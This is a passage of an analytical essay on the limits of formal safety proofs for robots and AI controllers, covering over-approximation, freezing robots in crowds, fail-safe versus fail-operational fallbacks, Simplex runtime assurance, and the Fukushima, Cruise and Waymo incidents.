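Defenders of formal methods can reply that all safety methods have this limit. Smith agrees that people also reason with incomplete models, and thinks giving a person a few seconds to decide on a nuclear strike is as worrying as giving a computer that decision.

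But the methods don't all miss the same things. In a test in the corridor, the robot runs on the real floor, so it may slide even if nobody has thought of water. Such a test covers few situations, but it includes everything present in each of them. A simulation lacks this advantage because, as Smith points out, it too runs on a model. Fonseca and colleagues used review and testing to find what the proofs had missed, while the proofs appear to have eliminated protocol errors that testing often misses. The reply is therefore a good argument for combining proofs with real-world tests, but it doesn't make the proofs more complete.

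Another reply is that writing a model down makes its gaps easier to find. Smith accepts that attempting a proof forces programmers to make their model explicit and often uncovers mistakes. Knowing exactly where the verified part ended also helped Fonseca and colleagues test the remaining code, and their tests detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

A written model can provide clues about the variables it omits. The doorway model gives the robot's braking as 2 m/s², which implies that nothing in the corridor changes it. A reviewer who asks what could change each constant will probably think of a wet floor. But the same review would not uncover the battery fire, because no number in the model is related to it.

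The most direct way to cover events the model cannot express is to let the tracked variables change in any way at all, which is called unlimited havoc. The model then covers every effect that an omitted cause could have on those variables, including complete brake failure, so the designers could not prove any speed above zero safe. To prove anything useful, they have to limit the effects, which again requires an assumption about the causes they left out.

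Some of these limits are much better supported than others. Murray can calculate how far rounding shifts a network's outputs because a published standard defines how computers should round. A limit on braking has to come from measurements on floors, since no standard determines how slippery a floor can be, and a new cleaning product could make that limit wrong.

A model that tracks only the robot's position and speed can't represent a burning battery, even if it lets those values change without limit. Designers still depend on someone to think of hazards that the tracked variables can't describe and add them to the model.

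## How the qualification problem returns as over-conservatism

Designers who over-approximate have to rule out possibilities one at a time before they can prove that a robot can safely move at all, and they can't know in advance when they have ruled out enough. This is another form of the qualification problem, because they have to rule out the unlisted exceptions that default closure would let them ignore.

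McCarthy's river puzzle already contains this second list, since whoever poses it has to rule out the bridge, then the helicopter, then the winged horse. McCarthy suspects that the only certain way to prevent such proposals is to write out the intended representation in full. That representation describes a situation by the numbers of missionaries, cannibals and boats on the starting bank, so the puzzle begins at (3, 3, 1) and ends at (0, 0, 0). Closing the vocabulary in this way ends the list of exclusions, because a solution cannot include a helicopter if no number represents one.

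Thielscher (1996), in *Causality and the Qualification Problem*, imagines a driver who parks in a neighbourhood where someone is known to put potatoes in tail pipes. In the model, waiting has two possible outcomes, one with a potato and one without, so the driver can no longer conclude that the engine will start. An over-approximating model allows both outcomes in every neighbourhood until the modeller adds an axiom that rules out such a person.

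### Why a more permissive model proves fewer policies safe

Let M be the set of steps that a model allows. For a policy π, let B(π, M) be the behaviours that can occur when the system follows π and every step belongs to M. Let Safe(M) be the set of policies for which none of these behaviours reaches a forbidden state. Then:

If M ⊆ M′, then Safe(M′) ⊆ Safe(M).

1. Take any policy π in Safe(M′).
2. A behaviour in B(π, M) uses only steps from M. These steps are also in M′, so the behaviour is in B(π, M′).
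3. No behaviour in B(π, M′) reaches a forbidden state, so none in B(π, M) does either. Therefore π is in Safe(M).

Enlarging the model can remove policies from the safe set or leave the set unchanged, but it can never add one. (A particular tool may still prove more with a larger model, because a coarse model can be easier to search. The theorem is about which policies are safe in the model, whether or not a tool can find the proof.)

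Adding an exclusion keeps every policy that was already safe and may allow the proof to cover others. Designers who need a faster robot can therefore always get one by excluding more, and the proof will still be valid even if an exclusion is false.

### The doorway as the person's speed rises

At the blind doorway, the faster a person may approach, the lower the speed that designers can prove safe. Suppose the robot has to keep to its top provable speed along a 20 m corridor lined with such doorways:

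| Limit on the person's speed | Top provable speed of the robot | Time for 20 m |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m/s | 2.6 m/s | 8 s |
| 1.5 m/s | 1.4 m/s | 14 s |
| 3 m/s | 0.7 m/s | 29 s |
| 4.5 m/s | 0.3 m/s | 75 s |
| 6 m/s | 0 m/s | never arrives |

At 6 m/s, the person covers the whole 3 m while the robot is still reacting, so even a very slow robot would still be moving when they collide.

Many people can run at six metres per second (about 22 km/h) over a short distance, and the fastest runners reach twice that speed. A limit that nobody could break would therefore keep the robot parked, and any limit that lets it move excludes speeds that people can reach. Designers who choose 3 m/s are disregarding people who run out of the doorway. They may have good reasons, such as a year of recordings in which nobody ran, but they are still judging which exceptions matter, as McCarthy's traveller does with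 sea monsters.

The proof needs three other limits: the robot detects the person at least 3 m away, reacts within 0.5 s and brakes at 2 m/s² or harder. If any one of these is missing, the top provable speed is zero, because the person might first appear at the bumper, or the robot might brake too late or hardly slow down. Designers must therefore exclude four possibilities before they can prove any speed above zero safe. They have also excluded others without writing them down, such as someone pushing the robot from behind.

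### How caution accumulates over time

A small allowance for error can grow with every step of a calculation. Suppose a robot stores a crate's position relative to itself as two coordinates, each accurate to within 1 cm, so the possible positions fill a small square. When the robot turns by exactly 45° on the spot, this square tilts relative to the robot. Intervals can describe only upright rectangles, so the analyser replaces the tilted square with the smallest upright one that contains it, which is √2 times as wide. The next turn starts from this larger square.

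After eight turns the robot faces its original direction and the true error is still 1 cm, but the calculated error is 16 cm. After another eight turns, the calculated error is 2.56 m. Smaller turns make it larger still, with one full circle in steps of 1° giving about 4.8 m. Mathematicians call this the *wrapping effect*, because each step wraps the true region in a larger one.

Caution can also accumulate when a model includes probabilities. A *Markov decision process* gives the probability of every possible next state for each state and action. A *robust* Markov decision process gives a set of probability distributions instead, as do the world models that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. The analysis then assumes the worst distribution in the set, which in the usual version can differ at every step.

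Suppose a cleaner works in either the north or the south corridor each morning. The probability of north is the same every day, but the designers know only that it lies between 20% and 80%. The robot alternates between the corridors. If the probability is p, the expected number of meetings over 100 mornings is

50p + 50(1 − p) = 50

whatever p is. A robust process can use 80% on the mornings when the robot goes north and 20% when it goes south, which gives 80 meetings. If the designers allow at most 60, it rejects a plan that is acceptable for every possible value of p.

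The standard algorithms work backwards from the last step and find the worst case for each step separately, which keeps the calculation manageable. Requiring the same p at every step usually makes the calculation much harder. It also assumes that the cleaner won't change habits halfway through, which might be false.

### A budget for things going wrong

Worst-case reasoning is often most wasteful when it assumes that everything goes wrong at once. Dimitris Bertsimas and Melvyn Sim, in *The Price of Robustness* (2004), proposed limiting how many uncertain quantities may take their worst values together. This limit, usually written Γ, is now called a *budget of uncertainty*. If quantity i is normally cᵢ and may increase by up to dᵢ, the largest total that a proof has to cover is

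the sum of all the cᵢ + the sum of the Γ largest dᵢ

Suppose ten doorways lie between a robot and its charger. Passing through each uses 1 Wh, or 1.6 Wh if someone makes the robot stop and start again. The battery holds 12 Wh, and the designers want to prove that the robot never runs out of charge in front of a fire exit.

| Doorways where someone may interfere (Γ) | Energy needed | Proved with 12 Wh |
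|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 Wh | yes |
| 3 | 11.8 Wh | yes |
| 4 | 12.4 Wh | no |
| 10 | 16.0 Wh | no |

A budget of 0 is default closure, since it assumes that nobody interferes, while a budget of 10 covers every combination. With a budget of 3, the designers assume that at most three doorways will cause trouble, but they don't have to say which ones.

If each of the ten doorways has an independent 10% chance that someone interferes, more than three people interfere on only 1.3% of trips. But people often leave their offices together, for example when a meeting ends. If all ten doorways were busy on the same 10% of trips and empty on the rest, the robot would exceed its budget on 10% of trips, although each doorway would be no busier than before. Choosing Γ therefore again requires a judgement about which exceptions to disregard, but these exceptions are combinations of events instead of single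 events.

### Robots that freeze in crowds

Robots have run into this problem in real crowds, and *Unfreezing the robot* (Trautman and Krause, 2010) calls it the *freezing robot problem*. Once a robot's surroundings are complex enough, its planning software classifies every way forward as unsafe, and the robot stops or makes unnecessary detours.

Accumulated uncertainty is part of the cause. Trautman (2013), in *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds*, explains that with standard prediction methods, the region where each person might be grows with every step into the future, until these regions block all the paths. Better predictions seem the obvious remedy, but Trautman argues that even perfect ones would not be enough:

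1. Suppose the robot knows exactly where everyone will walk and treats those paths as fixed.
2. The room has a fixed area, so each additional person leaves the robot less space.
3. In a dense enough crowd, no acceptable path remains. A few people walking shoulder to shoulder can be enough to force a detour.
4. Uncertainty about the paths only increases the space that might be occupied.

People get through dense crowds because others make room for them. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) distinguishes overly cautious predictions from the failure to model this cooperation.

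Trautman's solution is to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's. His software starts with a separate prediction for each person and for the robot. It then multiplies the probability of each combined future by a factor for every pair and every moment:

1 − α·exp(−d²/(2h²))

Here d is the distance between the two, h sets what distance counts as too close, and α is just below 1. The factor is near 1 when they are far apart and near 0 when they almost touch. Futures in which a person and the robot both swerve slightly therefore become more likely than futures in which they collide, and the robot follows its own path in the most likely future. If a person doesn't yield, new observations outweigh the expectation of cooperation, and the robot goes around.

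Trautman first tested this on a video of people outside a university building in Zurich. In ten runs, he gave each planner the same start and goal as a pedestrian who had walked through the crowd. The paths averaged 378 pixels for the pedestrians, 370 for the cooperative planner and 403 for a planner that did not model cooperation. The difference between the planners is modest, and the test can't show whether people would make room for a robot, because the real pedestrian had already opened the gap.

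Trautman then spent about three months testing a robot in a Caltech dining hall, where it had to travel 6 m through the lunchtime crowd at up to 0.3 m/s. He followed it and stopped it whenever a collision seemed imminent. Each run he stopped counted as unsafe. The planner that expected no cooperation was unsafe in 63% of 126 runs, and the cooperative planner in 19% of 108. Both consistently failed above 0.8 people per square metre.

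The comparison somewhat exaggerates the benefit, because more of the cooperative planner's runs were in sparse crowds. If the other planner had faced the same mix of crowd densities and failed at the same rate at each density, it would have been unsafe in about 48% of runs, still two and a half times the cooperative planner's rate. Many of the other planner's failures came from avoiding people too much. It often crept along the walls, and the robot couldn't steer precisely enough to do that safely.

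Neither planner covered the worst case. Even the one that assumed no cooperation planned around only each person's most probable path. So a robot that had to allow for every path a person could take would have had even fewer options.

### When people don't cooperate

Later researchers have made cooperation models faster and more flexible. *Mixed Strategy Nash Equilibrium for Crowd Navigation* (Sun, Baldini and colleagues, 2024) treats crossing a crowd as a game in which each participant balances the risk of collision against leaving a preferred path. The software looks for an equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing only their own plan, and predicts a range of likely reactions for each person instead of a single one.

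Sun and colleagues tested the software in 33 episodes of recorded pedestrian traffic, averaging 44 people each. The robot collided once and never froze, while the basic route planner underneath had 37 collisions when used alone. The robot also completed ten live runs among four to ten people without a collision, but it came too close to someone in 18 of 100 simulated trials with five pedestrians. The researchers acknowledge that people may not cooperate as the software assumes, and they describe the live runs as demonstrations, not a benchmark.

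Their comparison also shows that a guarantee can depend on cooperation. *Optimal reciprocal collision avoidance* (ORCA) prevents collisions if everyone follows it. In the simulated trials, where the pedestrians also followed ORCA, a robot using it had no collisions. Among the recorded pedestrians, who did not follow it and could not react to the robot, it had 15 collisions in 33 episodes. Trautman had tried an earlier version of the rule in the dining hall and found it unsafe even with a single pedestrian, partly because his tracking data were noisy.

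Recorded pedestrians never make room, so they are an unfair test of a robot that expects them to. Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues (2026), in *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance*, studied live reactions instead. Eighty people, two at a time, built towers of blocks in a square workspace 3.5 m wide while a robot drove between the tables. The researchers measured how much each party did to avoid an approaching collision. Positive numbers mean moving out of the way, and negative ones mean moving towards a more direct collision:

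| Site | Robot | Robot's effort to avoid people | People's effort to avoid the robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 24.5 kg | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Toulouse | 227 kg | 0.18 | 0.02 |

At both sites the robot did significantly more than the people, and in Michigan the people on average did nothing to help. The two prediction methods that allowed for cooperation brought no overall improvement, and people and robot together got more done when the robot ignored the people. Stratton and colleagues suspect that the smaller robot was easier to ignore, but they can't separate this from other differences between the sites. If they are right, a model of cooperation that works for one robot may fail for a smaller one in the same room.

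Other recent work relies more on what the crowd is already doing. The robot in *HiCrowd* (2026) joins streams of people, and it froze less often than any of the alternatives in the paper's tests, including tests with recorded pedestrians, who couldn't react. Several learned methods collided more often with these pedestrians. It isn't clear how far such results carry over to denser crowds. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (2026) points out that many demonstrations in dense crowds don't include tests at higher densities than the developers had used.

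### Which kinds of caution better models can remove

Defenders of over-approximation can reply that most of this caution comes from crude models, and that better ones will remove it. They are right about the wrapping effect. If the analyser stores the crate's possible positions as a square that can tilt, the calculated error stays at 1 cm, and the proof needs no new assumption about the world. The same is true of the program loop once the analyser tracks odd and even numbers.

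Other improvements exclude things that could happen. They assume that the cleaner's habits stay the same, that no more than three doorways are busy, and that people make room for the robot. Even when a robot measures a person's speed, and so no longer has to assume that everyone might run, it still has to assume a limit on how quickly a walking person can speed up.

Each such assumption adds to the chance that the proof doesn't apply. If a proof depends on 20 assumptions and each is false on 1% of trips, the proof may not apply on as many as 20% of trips, or about 18% if the failures are independent. Designers who tighten a model until the robot is fast enough may not notice how much they are assuming, because each new assumption looks minor by itself.

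Despite this objection, tightening can still be reasonable if the robot can recover when an assumption fails. Trautman's robot moved at no more than 0.3 m/s and could halt almost at once, so it usually did little harm when it wrongly predicted that someone would step aside. A robot driving at 2 m/s could injure someone before it corrected the same mistake.

### How far the parallel with McCarthy's problem goes

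In both problems, logic cannot determine when to stop adding to the list. The axiom that nobody runs doesn't follow from the rest of the robot's model, just as nothing in the river puzzle implies that the boat is undamaged. Thielscher calls a failure *miraculous* if it happens even though the agent has excluded every cause it can imagine. Likewise, designers may exclude every way they know for a robot to hit someone, and an accident may still have a cause they didn't imagine.

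However, if designers rely on default closure and forget an exception, the proof succeeds and nothing warns them. If they over-approximate and forget an exclusion, the proof fails, and the verifier can often produce a counterexample, such as a person running at 6 m/s. The designers can then decide whether to slow the robot down or exclude runners from the model. The verifier can't produce counterexamples involving anything the model has no variable for.

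One exclusion can also replace a long list of conditions, as the lower limit on braking does, while McCarthy's traveller has to consider each part of the boat separately. Unlike the traveller, someone writing a proof can tell when to stop adding exclusions, because a successful proof shows that they are sufficient, though not that they are true.

The lists also differ in purpose, because McCarthy and Thielscher want to establish that an action succeeds, whereas a safety proof only has to show that it does no harm. For example, a car that won't start because of a potato in its tail pipe doesn't hit anyone. Designers can therefore ignore many of the conditions on the qualification list if they only want to prove that a robot is safe, but they need those conditions to prove that it also delivers its parcels.

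## Whether doing nothing is a safe fallback

When designers can't prove any useful action safe, they usually have the machine do nothing. A robot stops, a program refuses a request and a reactor shuts down. Doing nothing is then the *fallback policy*, the behaviour a system switches to when it can't prove its preferred action safe. It protects people only if the machine can safely be left in the resulting state.

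### Why inaction is so easy to prove safe

If a parked robot ignores every command, an engineer needs only the invariant that its speed is zero to prove that it never hits anyone while moving. The one-line proof holds for any number of people on any floor, as long as nobody pushes the robot.

The same is true of software that checks another program's commands. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) write in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that "achieving only safety is trivial", because the checker can reject every new command. Computer scientists therefore pair safety with a requirement of progress, called liveness.

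Doing nothing satisfies a safety property only if none of the events the property forbids can happen by themselves. "The fire exit is clear within 20 seconds of an alarm" is a safety property because it forbids a bad event, the twentieth second passing with the exit blocked. A robot parked in the exit violates this property by doing nothing.

### When a system can safely be left alone

Let K be the set of acceptable states. Two smaller sets determine which fallbacks work:

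- I contains the states from which every behaviour stays in K while the system does nothing.
- V contains the states from which at least one policy keeps every behaviour in K from then on. Mathematicians call this set the *viability kernel*.

Doing nothing is a policy, so I ⊆ V ⊆ K. Inaction is a safe fallback from exactly the states in I. In the rest of V, the system can stay safe only by acting, and outside V no policy can guarantee safety, even if nothing bad has happened yet. Roboticists call a state an *inevitable collision state* if the robot will collide with something whatever it does.

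The robot from the blind doorway takes 0.5 s to react and then brakes at 2 m/s², so it needs 2 m to stop from 2 m/s. In a corridor too narrow for swerving, with a crate ahead, its possible states include these:

| State | If it does nothing | If it brakes | Where the state belongs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving at 2 m/s, crate 1.5 m ahead | hits the crate | hits the crate | outside V |
| Moving at 2 m/s, crate 2.5 m ahead | hits the crate | stops 0.5 m short | in V but not in I |
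| Parked, crate 1.5 m ahead | stays parked | stays parked | in I |

Here "doing nothing" means holding the present speed. Braking is an action, and it has to work.

Engineers can compute the viability kernel by starting with K and repeatedly removing every state from which no action is certain to lead to a remaining state. Suppose a robot uses one unit of charge per step, whether it moves or stands still, and must never run out away from its charger. The first round removes the states with one unit left and the charger more than one step away. The second removes those with two units left and the charger more than two steps away, and so on. The remaining states have at least as many units of charge as steps to the charger. Standing still indefinitely is safe only at the charger, because the battery runs down everywhere else.

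### A robot halted in a fire exit

Suppose the robot's monitor reports a fault just as the robot reaches a fire exit. The exit is 1 m wide and the robot is 0.6 m wide. The robot stops there and waits, which satisfies its specification that it must not touch anyone while moving. If a fire then starts, people have to squeeze past it through a 0.4 m gap.

A full shutdown can turn a recoverable situation into an unrecoverable one. If the robot has only paused, it can drive out of the way within a few seconds of the alarm, so its state is still viable. But many machines cut the power to their motors in an emergency and wait for a technician to reset them. Inaction is then the only policy left, so the robot is safe only if its state belongs to I.

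The designers could add the 20-second rule to the specification. Before entering the exit, the robot would then have to prove that it could get out even if its main controller failed. But the designers would have to think of fires first, since a model without fires gives no reason to distinguish a fire exit from the rest of the corridor.

### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

A *fail-safe* system responds to a failure by moving to a state where it can safely stay. On many trains, air pressure holds the brakes off, so a burst pipe applies them. A *fail-operational* system keeps working after a failure, at least long enough to reach such a state. An airliner has several flight-control computers because it can't stop in mid-air.

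Some systems have to stop one process and keep another running to stay safe. On March 11, 2011, an earthquake triggered the automatic shutdown of the three reactors then running at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan. The control rods went in and the chain reactions stopped, but the fuel still needed cooling because the radioactive products of fission continue to release *decay heat*. This heat is roughly 6% of a reactor's full thermal power just after shutdown and 0.5% a day later. For a reactor with a thermal power of 2,400 MW, 0.5% is 12 MW, enough to boil away about 17 tonnes of cold water an hour.

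The earthquake had cut the plant off from the grid, and about 50 minutes later a tsunami flooded most of the emergency generators. Without sufficient cooling, all three cores melted. An independent commission set up by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the accident was man-made. It reported that regulators had told plant operators they didn't need to consider a prolonged loss of all power, because it was improbable and other measures were in place. Shutting down was a fail-safe way to stop the chain reaction, but the reactors also needed fail-operational cooling, which they didn't have.

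A fail-safe default made things worse at Unit 1, the oldest reactor at Fukushima Daiichi. According to the Japanese government's investigation committee, the valves on a cooling system that could work without pumps closed or nearly closed when they lost control power. The designers had chosen that default to contain radioactive steam if a pipe broke. It was the right response to a leak, but in this accident the danger was overheating, and the default disabled the cooling.

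### Robotaxis that moved or stopped at the wrong time

The same conflict between defaults occurred in San Francisco on October 2, 2023, involving the Cruise robotaxi that Koopman and Widen criticise for dragging a pedestrian. The car had stopped after hitting her, but its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and carried out a fallback designed to get a damaged car out of traffic. It pulled over, dragging her about 6 m.

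California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24, declaring the cars unsafe for public operation. In November, Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars. According to the recall notice, the software could make a car pull over after some crashes when it should have stayed where it was.

Two years later, staying still was the problem. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Cars operated by Waymo, another robotaxi company, treat a dark signal as a four-way stop but sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo says in *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) that it set up these checks "out of an abundance of caution" when its service was new. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many asked for confirmation at once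 that the requests piled up while the cars waited.

The city described the effects to the state regulator in the *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026). By Waymo's own count, 829 of its cars were in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and they stalled for more than two minutes 1,593 times. In 96% of these cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The city also reported incidents from its own records, which it considers incomplete:

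- One stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes.
- Another blocked a fire unit on its way to a burning building.
- A bus or tram had to wait 41 minutes.
- Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on the phone, mostly on hold.

These figures come from a party that wants stricter rules, and SFMTA concedes that it is hard to separate the effects of the stalled cars from those of the power cut. Waymo told the regulator that its cars had obstructed emergency vehicles in a "small number of instances", according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Both accounts may be accurate, since one blocked ambulance can matter more than many short delays. Waymo apologised for the disruption at a city hearing in March 2026, according to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. By then,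 people had had to retrieve at least 63 cars.

Waiting for confirmation is a reasonable fallback for one car, but the robotaxis all relied on the same staff to respond. Suppose the staff can handle 20 requests a minute and 10 normally arrive. If a power cut raises this to 30 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 cars every minute. After half an hour, 300 cars are waiting, and the newest will wait 15 minutes. A proof that considers each car separately would not account for this backlog. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the street may require moving the cars in a particular order.

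Koopman and Widen had warned of such cases in 2024. They described earlier mass strandings, one of them attributed to a concert that overloaded the mobile phone network, and asked what would happen if a disaster cut the power to traffic lights. They argue that a car can raise the risk to society by immobilising itself to avoid a crash. They suggest simple constraints on behaviour, because designers can't analyse every effect on a city. One would have a car leave the traffic lanes when a fire engine with lights and sirens on is nearby, even if the software detects no risk of a collision.

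A rule to stay still would have prevented the dragging, and a rule to keep moving would have prevented many of the delays. Neither would be safe as the only fallback, because the right choice depends on what is under, behind and around the car.

### The Simplex architecture

*Simplex*, which dates from the 1990s, is control engineers' standard method for making sure that a fallback is still possible when a system needs it. It combines an *advanced controller*, which performs well but is unverified, with a simpler *baseline controller* as a backup. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) emphasises that the machine stays under proper control even if the advanced controller has bugs. It also extends the method to systems with many components with assume-guarantee contracts.

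The classic version repeats three steps:

1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. A *decision module* checks whether the baseline controller could still keep the system safe after the command, allowing for everything that might happen before the next check.
3. If it could, the system carries out the command. If not, the baseline controller takes over.

Suppose the robot is driving at 2 m/s towards a crate 2.1 m away, it needs 2 m to stop, and the decision module checks every tenth of a second. If the robot drives on until the next check, it will be 1.9 m from the crate, too close to stop in time. The decision module therefore has to start braking now, and the robot halts 10 cm from the crate. In viability terms, the advanced controller may act only while the system stays among the states from which the backup can recover.

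The backup needs its own proof, and the survey *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two ways to provide one. Some engineers verify the baseline controller, the decision module and the switching boundary in advance. Others leave the baseline controller unverified and check each of its plans during operation.

### Checking each backup plan during operation

Mehmood and colleagues take the second route, because good controllers often use neural networks or complicated optimisation and are hard to verify in advance. Their *black-box* version of Simplex always keeps a stored backup plan, a sequence of commands that it has already checked. At every step:

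1. The advanced controller proposes one command.
2. The baseline controller builds a plan that begins with this command and then makes the system safe. For the robot, the plan might be to drive for another tenth of a second and then brake to a halt.
3. The decision module checks the new plan. If the future is uncertain, it computes all the states that the system could reach.
4. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. If it is unsafe, or the check takes too long, the stored plan remains.
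5. The system carries out the first command of the stored plan and deletes it. When only one command is left, the system repeats that command forever.

The proof is by induction. The stored plan is permanently safe at the start, and the decision module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan. After the system carries out one command of such a plan, the rest of the plan is permanently safe from the new state. The system therefore stays safe whatever the two controllers propose.

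In a simulation by Mehmood and colleagues, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft across a circle. Two aircraft collided when the checks were off, but with the checks on, all 15 aircraft in the largest case shown crossed while keeping 1,500 feet apart.

A second theorem addresses the checker that rejects everything. Suppose every command from the advanced controller leaves a permanently safe plan available, the baseline controller always finds such a plan, and the decision module always accepts it. The advanced controller then keeps full control, a property Mehmood and colleagues call *transparency*. Transparency is weaker than progress, because an advanced controller that never moves also keeps full control. But it guarantees that, under these conditions, the safety check isn't what prevents the system from working.

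The checks protect against bad controllers but not a bad model. If the model wrongly assumes a dry floor, every stored plan does too.

Whether a plan is "permanently safe" also depends on what the model includes. Mehmood and colleagues suggest that a fast-moving group of aircraft could fly in separate circles until people intervene. That plan is safe forever in a model that ignores fuel limits, but real aircraft have to land. Likewise, a plan that ends with the robot standing still is permanently safe only if standing still is acceptable wherever the robot stops. The architecture guarantees that the robot can reach a state defined as safe in the specification, but the designers decide which states those are.

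### Shutting down unless someone renews the proof

Some advocates of guaranteed safe AI propose approving a system for only a limited time. At the end of each period, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier has approved the next period. A proof about the next ten seconds is usually much easier than one about the next year, because the set of possible futures is smaller.

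For this to be safe, the system has to be in I when its approval expires, or the proof has to cover a transition to a state in I. Suppose the verifier approves the robot's movements ten seconds at a time. If an approval expires while the robot is in the fire exit, a shutdown leaves it there. Each approval should therefore cover both the ten seconds and a retreat to a parking bay, much like a stored plan in black-box Simplex.

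Short periods don't by themselves reduce the risk that the model is wrong. Suppose the probability of an error is at most one in a million at each step, given that none has happened yet, and the robot takes ten steps a second. A ten-second period has 100 steps, so the proof applies throughout with a probability of at least 99.99%. But an eight-hour shift has 2,880 such periods, and the guaranteed probability for the whole shift is only about 75%, the same as with a single long approval. Renewing the approval helps if the verifier uses new observations to correct the model each time, but it adds no protection if the verifier reuses the same model without checking it.

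Expiry can also create a shared failure. If a thousand robots renew their approvals through one server, a fault in that server stops all of them within ten seconds, wherever they are.

### Measuring harm against doing nothing

In the thesis for ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme, Ammann gives an example of a specification that refers to inaction directly. It sets an upper limit on the probability of a harmful outcome "relative to a do-nothing counterfactual", meaning what would have happened if the system had done nothing. If H is the harmful outcome and π the system's policy, one way to write this is

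P(H under π) − P(H under doing nothing) ≤ δ

where δ is the largest increase in risk that people will accept.

If an earthquake has a 1% chance of causing a blackout, no controller can meet an absolute limit of 0.1%. The relative limit avoids this problem because it ignores harm that the system could neither cause nor prevent.

However, doing nothing always satisfies the limit, because the difference is then zero. The limit treats a controller that detects that a power line is about to overload and does not act the same as one that could not have helped. It therefore misses harms caused by inaction, so a separate requirement is needed that the system do its job.

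The meaning of "nothing" is also unclear for a system that is already in charge. Ammann lists the balancing of electricity grids among the programme's possible applications. A grid has to match supply to demand continuously, and a large mismatch can cause a blackout within seconds or minutes. Suppose an AI controller would have a 0.5% chance of causing or failing to prevent a blackout on a given day, and the regulator allows an increase of at most 0.1 percentage points. The figures are illustrative:

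| Meaning of "doing nothing" | Chance of a blackout under it | Change with the AI controller | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every power station disconnects | 100% | −99.5 points | passes |
| Every power station keeps following its last command | 60% | −59.5 points | passes |
| The previous control system stays in charge | 0.1% | +0.4 points | fails |

Under the first two baselines, a controller that is five times as likely to have a blackout as the system it replaced looks like a great improvement. The third baseline is the fairest comparison when the controller is new, but it is harder to use after ten years, when the old software is gone and the people who ran it have retired.

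The result also depends on when "doing nothing" begins. Suppose the comparison restarts at every moment, and the robot is driving at 2 m/s towards the crate. Doing nothing then means holding its speed, which ends in a collision, so failing to brake adds no harm by comparison. A robot could therefore drive itself into danger and still pass the comparison made just before it crashes. Comparing the whole trip with staying on the charger would count the collision as added harm.

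Finally, a difference between two probabilities allows the harms a policy prevents to offset the harms it causes. A policy that prevents five accidents and causes five others, to different people, has a net increase of zero. If the regulator wants to forbid this, the specification has to limit the probability of harm that would not have happened otherwise, though doing nothing also passes that test.

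Ammann proposes the relative limit as only part of a specification. In systems that control physical processes, the certified combination of controllers and monitor would also have to meet robustness and performance requirements. For a grid, one performance requirement could be an absolute limit on blackouts outside extreme events. An idle controller would fail this requirement, and the regulator could apply it without deciding what doing nothing means.

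### Designing a safe place to stop

Defenders of fail-safe design can reply that these cases show poor choices of where and how to stop, and that engineers can choose better ones. A train can usually stop safely on open track because the signals keep other trains away from it. Designers of newer reactors have also tried to make them safe to leave alone after a shutdown. Westinghouse's AP1000 uses gravity, evaporation and natural circulation to remove decay heat, and is designed to stay cool for 72 hours without operator action or outside power. This gives the operators time to bring more water.

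The delivery robot could have parking bays along the corridor and a rule against entering a fire exit without a checked plan for leaving it. If its wheels turned freely when the power failed, people could push it aside. But it would then roll away on a ramp, so the designers would have to keep it off ramps or add a brake that a bystander can release.

Cars on public streets have fewer safe places to stop, but companies can make a bad stop shorter. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* announces rules that require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. The rules also let local officials electronically order driverless cars out of an emergency area. They date from April 28, 2026, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026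 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Waymo is giving its cars information about power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions "more decisively". This should mean fewer stalled cars, but the cars will probably also cross some junctions without the human check that the company once thought prudent.

A designed safe state is safe only against the dangers its designers considered. Stopping a train on open track is usually safe, but stopping a burning train in a tunnel can trap the passengers in smoke, so many railways instruct drivers to continue to the next station or out of the tunnel if they can. An electricity grid has no safe stopped state, because hospitals, water pumps and traffic lights depend on it. A grid controller therefore has to fall back on another controller that can keep the grid running and whose safety proof doesn't depend on the assumption that has just failed.

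## Whether guaranteed safe AI can be conservative and still useful

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI often suggest using it to balance an electricity grid. An AI controller would choose which power stations to run, and a verifier would check each decision against a world model before it took effect. Allowing for more possibilities in the model makes the verifier's approvals more trustworthy, but it also means that fewer decisions are approved. Supporters believe a model can allow for enough possibilities to be trusted while still letting the controller do useful work. Critics doubt that anyone can build such a model for settings where advanced AI would be most dangerous.

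### Six levels of world model

Dalrymple and colleagues, who want world models to over-approximate the relevant effects wherever this is feasible, rank the possible models by how much safety each would provide if it worked:

| Level | World model |
|---|---|
| 0 | None. The assumptions are implicit in the training data |
| 1 | A trained simulator whose workings nobody can inspect |
| 2 | A learned collection of causal models, which developers test against models that people have written |
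| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited |
| 4 | Models with a formal proof that they are sound abstractions of the laws of physics |
| 5 | None. The specification has to hold in every possible world |

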